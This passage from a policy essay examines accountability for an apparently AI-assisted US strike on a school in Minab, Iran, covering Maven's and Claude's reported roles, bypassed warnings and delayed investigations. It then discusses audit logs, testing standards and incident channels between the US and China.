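Commanders had other chances to catch the mistake. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". A separate, optional vetting step checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it.

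Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site either. Michigan Public (2026) notes that Congress had created an office to prevent such accidents, and that Hegseth drastically scaled it back soon after taking office. Bloomberg reported that the teams had lost roughly 90 per cent of their staff across the department, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

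The role of Palantir's Maven system is clearer than it was in the spring. Officials told Bloomberg that the school site was entered into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. On this account, the software recommended a target that people had already mislabelled. Nothing public suggests that Maven found the school by itself or misread images of it. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. That is a serious concern, but probably separate from this error.

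In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources and Palantir may both be right that the software worked as intended, but over-reliance on it could still have contributed to the strike, because officers who thought the software had checked the records would have had less reason to check them.

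Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. The check was feasible, so the Pentagon could presumably have asked for it earlier. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, as saying that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

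Claude was reportedly built into Maven at the time and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. His uncertainty is believable because Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, but this also means a company may be unable to find out whether its model helped select a school as a target. In March, Central Command declined to answer reporters' questions about AI's role because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

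David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right. If an officer selected the target, the Tomahawk missiles did not need senior review under Directive 3000.09. The strike may therefore have complied with the directive's rules on approving weapons and still have broken the law of war.

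Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the US military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people were working at once and planners had prepared at least some of the list earlier. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for confirmation. The following records would settle most of the remaining disputes.

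| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The site's database entry, with the date of every edit and image | Whether reviewers saw a recent picture and missed the school, or never looked |
| The list that went into Maven and the recommendations that came out | Whether the software raised the site's priority or repeated one that people had set |
| Any text about the site that Claude received or produced | Whether a language model took part |
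| The warnings, with the name of whoever dismissed each one | Whether one commander set them all aside or many reviewers clicked past them |
| The time the approving officer had the file open, and what she viewed | Whether she had a real chance to notice the mistake |
| The investigator's report from April and the final version | Whether Central Command changed the findings |

The Pentagon could release much of this with its intelligence sources blacked out. The records would show what the approving officer could see and how long she had to consider it, though not what she was thinking.

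### Making the state answer

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. An independent general reportedly submitted a report to Central Command in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Hegseth's advisers told staff the general's report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A US official told CNN that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

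The military also skipped part of its usual review. Analysts first check whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, and they had done this within a week. DIA analysts normally then go through all the relevant intelligence to explain what happened. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered this analysis by early July, and Central Command had locked down the investigators' interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets.

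A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA review. But Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead, and that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse, was later fired.

Congress has asked for answers but received few. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March about the role of AI, and about two dozen Democratic senators later demanded the findings. A committee could issue a subpoena, but normally only with the majority's support. Republican losses in the midterms may make a subpoena more likely in the new Congress.

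The Pentagon's inspector general can also investigate, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who held the post, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them, so their successors have reason to doubt that the law would protect them from being dismissed the same way.

American courts are unlikely to help check whether the rules were kept. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and the owners sued, denying any link to terrorism. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the full D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because it considered the attack a political question that judges should not decide. Families from Minab would probably face the same obstacle if they sued.

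Reporters have therefore done most of the checking, relying largely on anonymous officials. Some of those officials may want to shift blame from one agency to another, or from people to software, which is another reason to want the records.

China has no comparable outside check, because the Party controls the legislature, the courts and the press. The Central Military Commission has its own discipline inspectors and auditors, who can punish corrupt or disobedient officers, but they answer to the chairman, so they can't hold him to account. They also depend on reports from units where officers have reasons to lie. When Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border in June 2020, China took eight months to acknowledge that four of its men had died. An American government can delay as long, but lawmakers and reporters can publicly contradict it in the meantime.

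### Auditing a war that did not grow

A single attack has a time, a place, a target and a list of people who approved it. War control succeeds when a war doesn't grow, which can have many causes. The leadership may have managed the war well, the enemy may have been cautious or weak, a third country may have mediated, or both sides may have been lucky. The Hainan crisis of 2001 ended without fighting even though, by Laird's account, the Chinese side refused to use the hotline.

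A good outcome proves little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that governments with good control get through 95 per cent of crises without escalation, and those with poor control get through 80 per cent. An auditor who is 50 per cent confident that a government's control is good should raise that to only 54 per cent after one crisis ends without escalation. She would need ten such crises in a row to reach 85 per cent. Serious crises between nuclear powers are too rare and too different from one another to provide such a series.

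A war that grows is also ambiguous evidence, because Chinese leaders may raise their objectives when things go well. An auditor could better examine how they made their decisions, including whether they wrote down their aims and limits before the fighting and who approved each change. The auditor could also check whether units stayed inside the limits and how long after an order to stop the last one fired. Software could record the units' actions quite reliably, but the records would belong to the leadership that set the limits, and nobody outside it could demand them.

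Americans find this level hard to audit too, because even a flawless log of strikes wouldn't show whether they brought strategic success. By the end of the first month, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran, and in July Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes bring strategic success.

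### Checks between rivals

An American analyst can count Chinese missile silos on satellite pictures, but not the drones that need an operator's approval to fire, because a drone that needs approval and one that doesn't may be the same aircraft with different software. Inspectors could ask to see the code, but its owner could change it an hour after they left. No military would let a rival study its targeting model closely enough to learn how to fool it. Wreckage seldom shows whether a person approved an attack, which is partly why the dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya has been hard to settle.

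Secure logs would get around some of these problems. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed that each weapon keep a sealed record of the human decision behind an attack. The state would give a treaty body only a digital fingerprint of the record. One way to do this is to link the fingerprints in a chain:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *rₙ*)

Here *rₙ* is the new record, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a function that turns any file into a short code. If *H* is secure, nobody can feasibly find another file with the same code. A rival can learn almost nothing from the fingerprints alone. If an attack is later in dispute, the state hands over the record and the treaty body recomputes its fingerprint. If anyone has altered the record since, the two fingerprints won't match.

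This would prove that a record is the original, but not that it was true when the system made it. A state could also leave an attack out of the log, and an approval given by reflex would look the same as a considered one. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to deposit fingerprints of their wartime logs with a treaty body soon. But both have reasons to start keeping such logs for their own use. The Pentagon needs to learn from its mistakes, and the Party wants to know whether its officers are falsifying their reports. A government that already had the logs could choose to disclose one after an accident.

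Shared test standards are easier to agree on. Bresnick proposes that American and Chinese officials discuss standards for testing military AI, along with limits on AI in nuclear command. The two sides could, for example, exchange methods for testing how a drone behaves when it loses its link or meets soldiers who are surrendering, without sharing software or scores. Neither could be sure that the other used the tests, but Chinese engineers have been asking for better standards anyway, and each country could benefit from a good method even if it distrusted the other.

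A channel for reporting incidents may be the most useful measure in a crisis. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that agreement, naval officers also met regularly to review dangerous encounters. Such routine contact between officers would suit China better than a presidential hotline, which its leaders might decline to answer. A message that a drone had malfunctioned could be a lie, but it would give the other side a reason to wait before responding, and a log could later support the claim.

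The two countries have already come close to needing such a channel. In September 2026 Torpey reported that an American special operations analyst had used a chatbot that wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. Standards for testing weapons wouldn't have covered the chatbot, and a log of attacks wouldn't have recorded the incident. With a channel open, a Chinese officer could at least have disputed the claim before anyone boarded.
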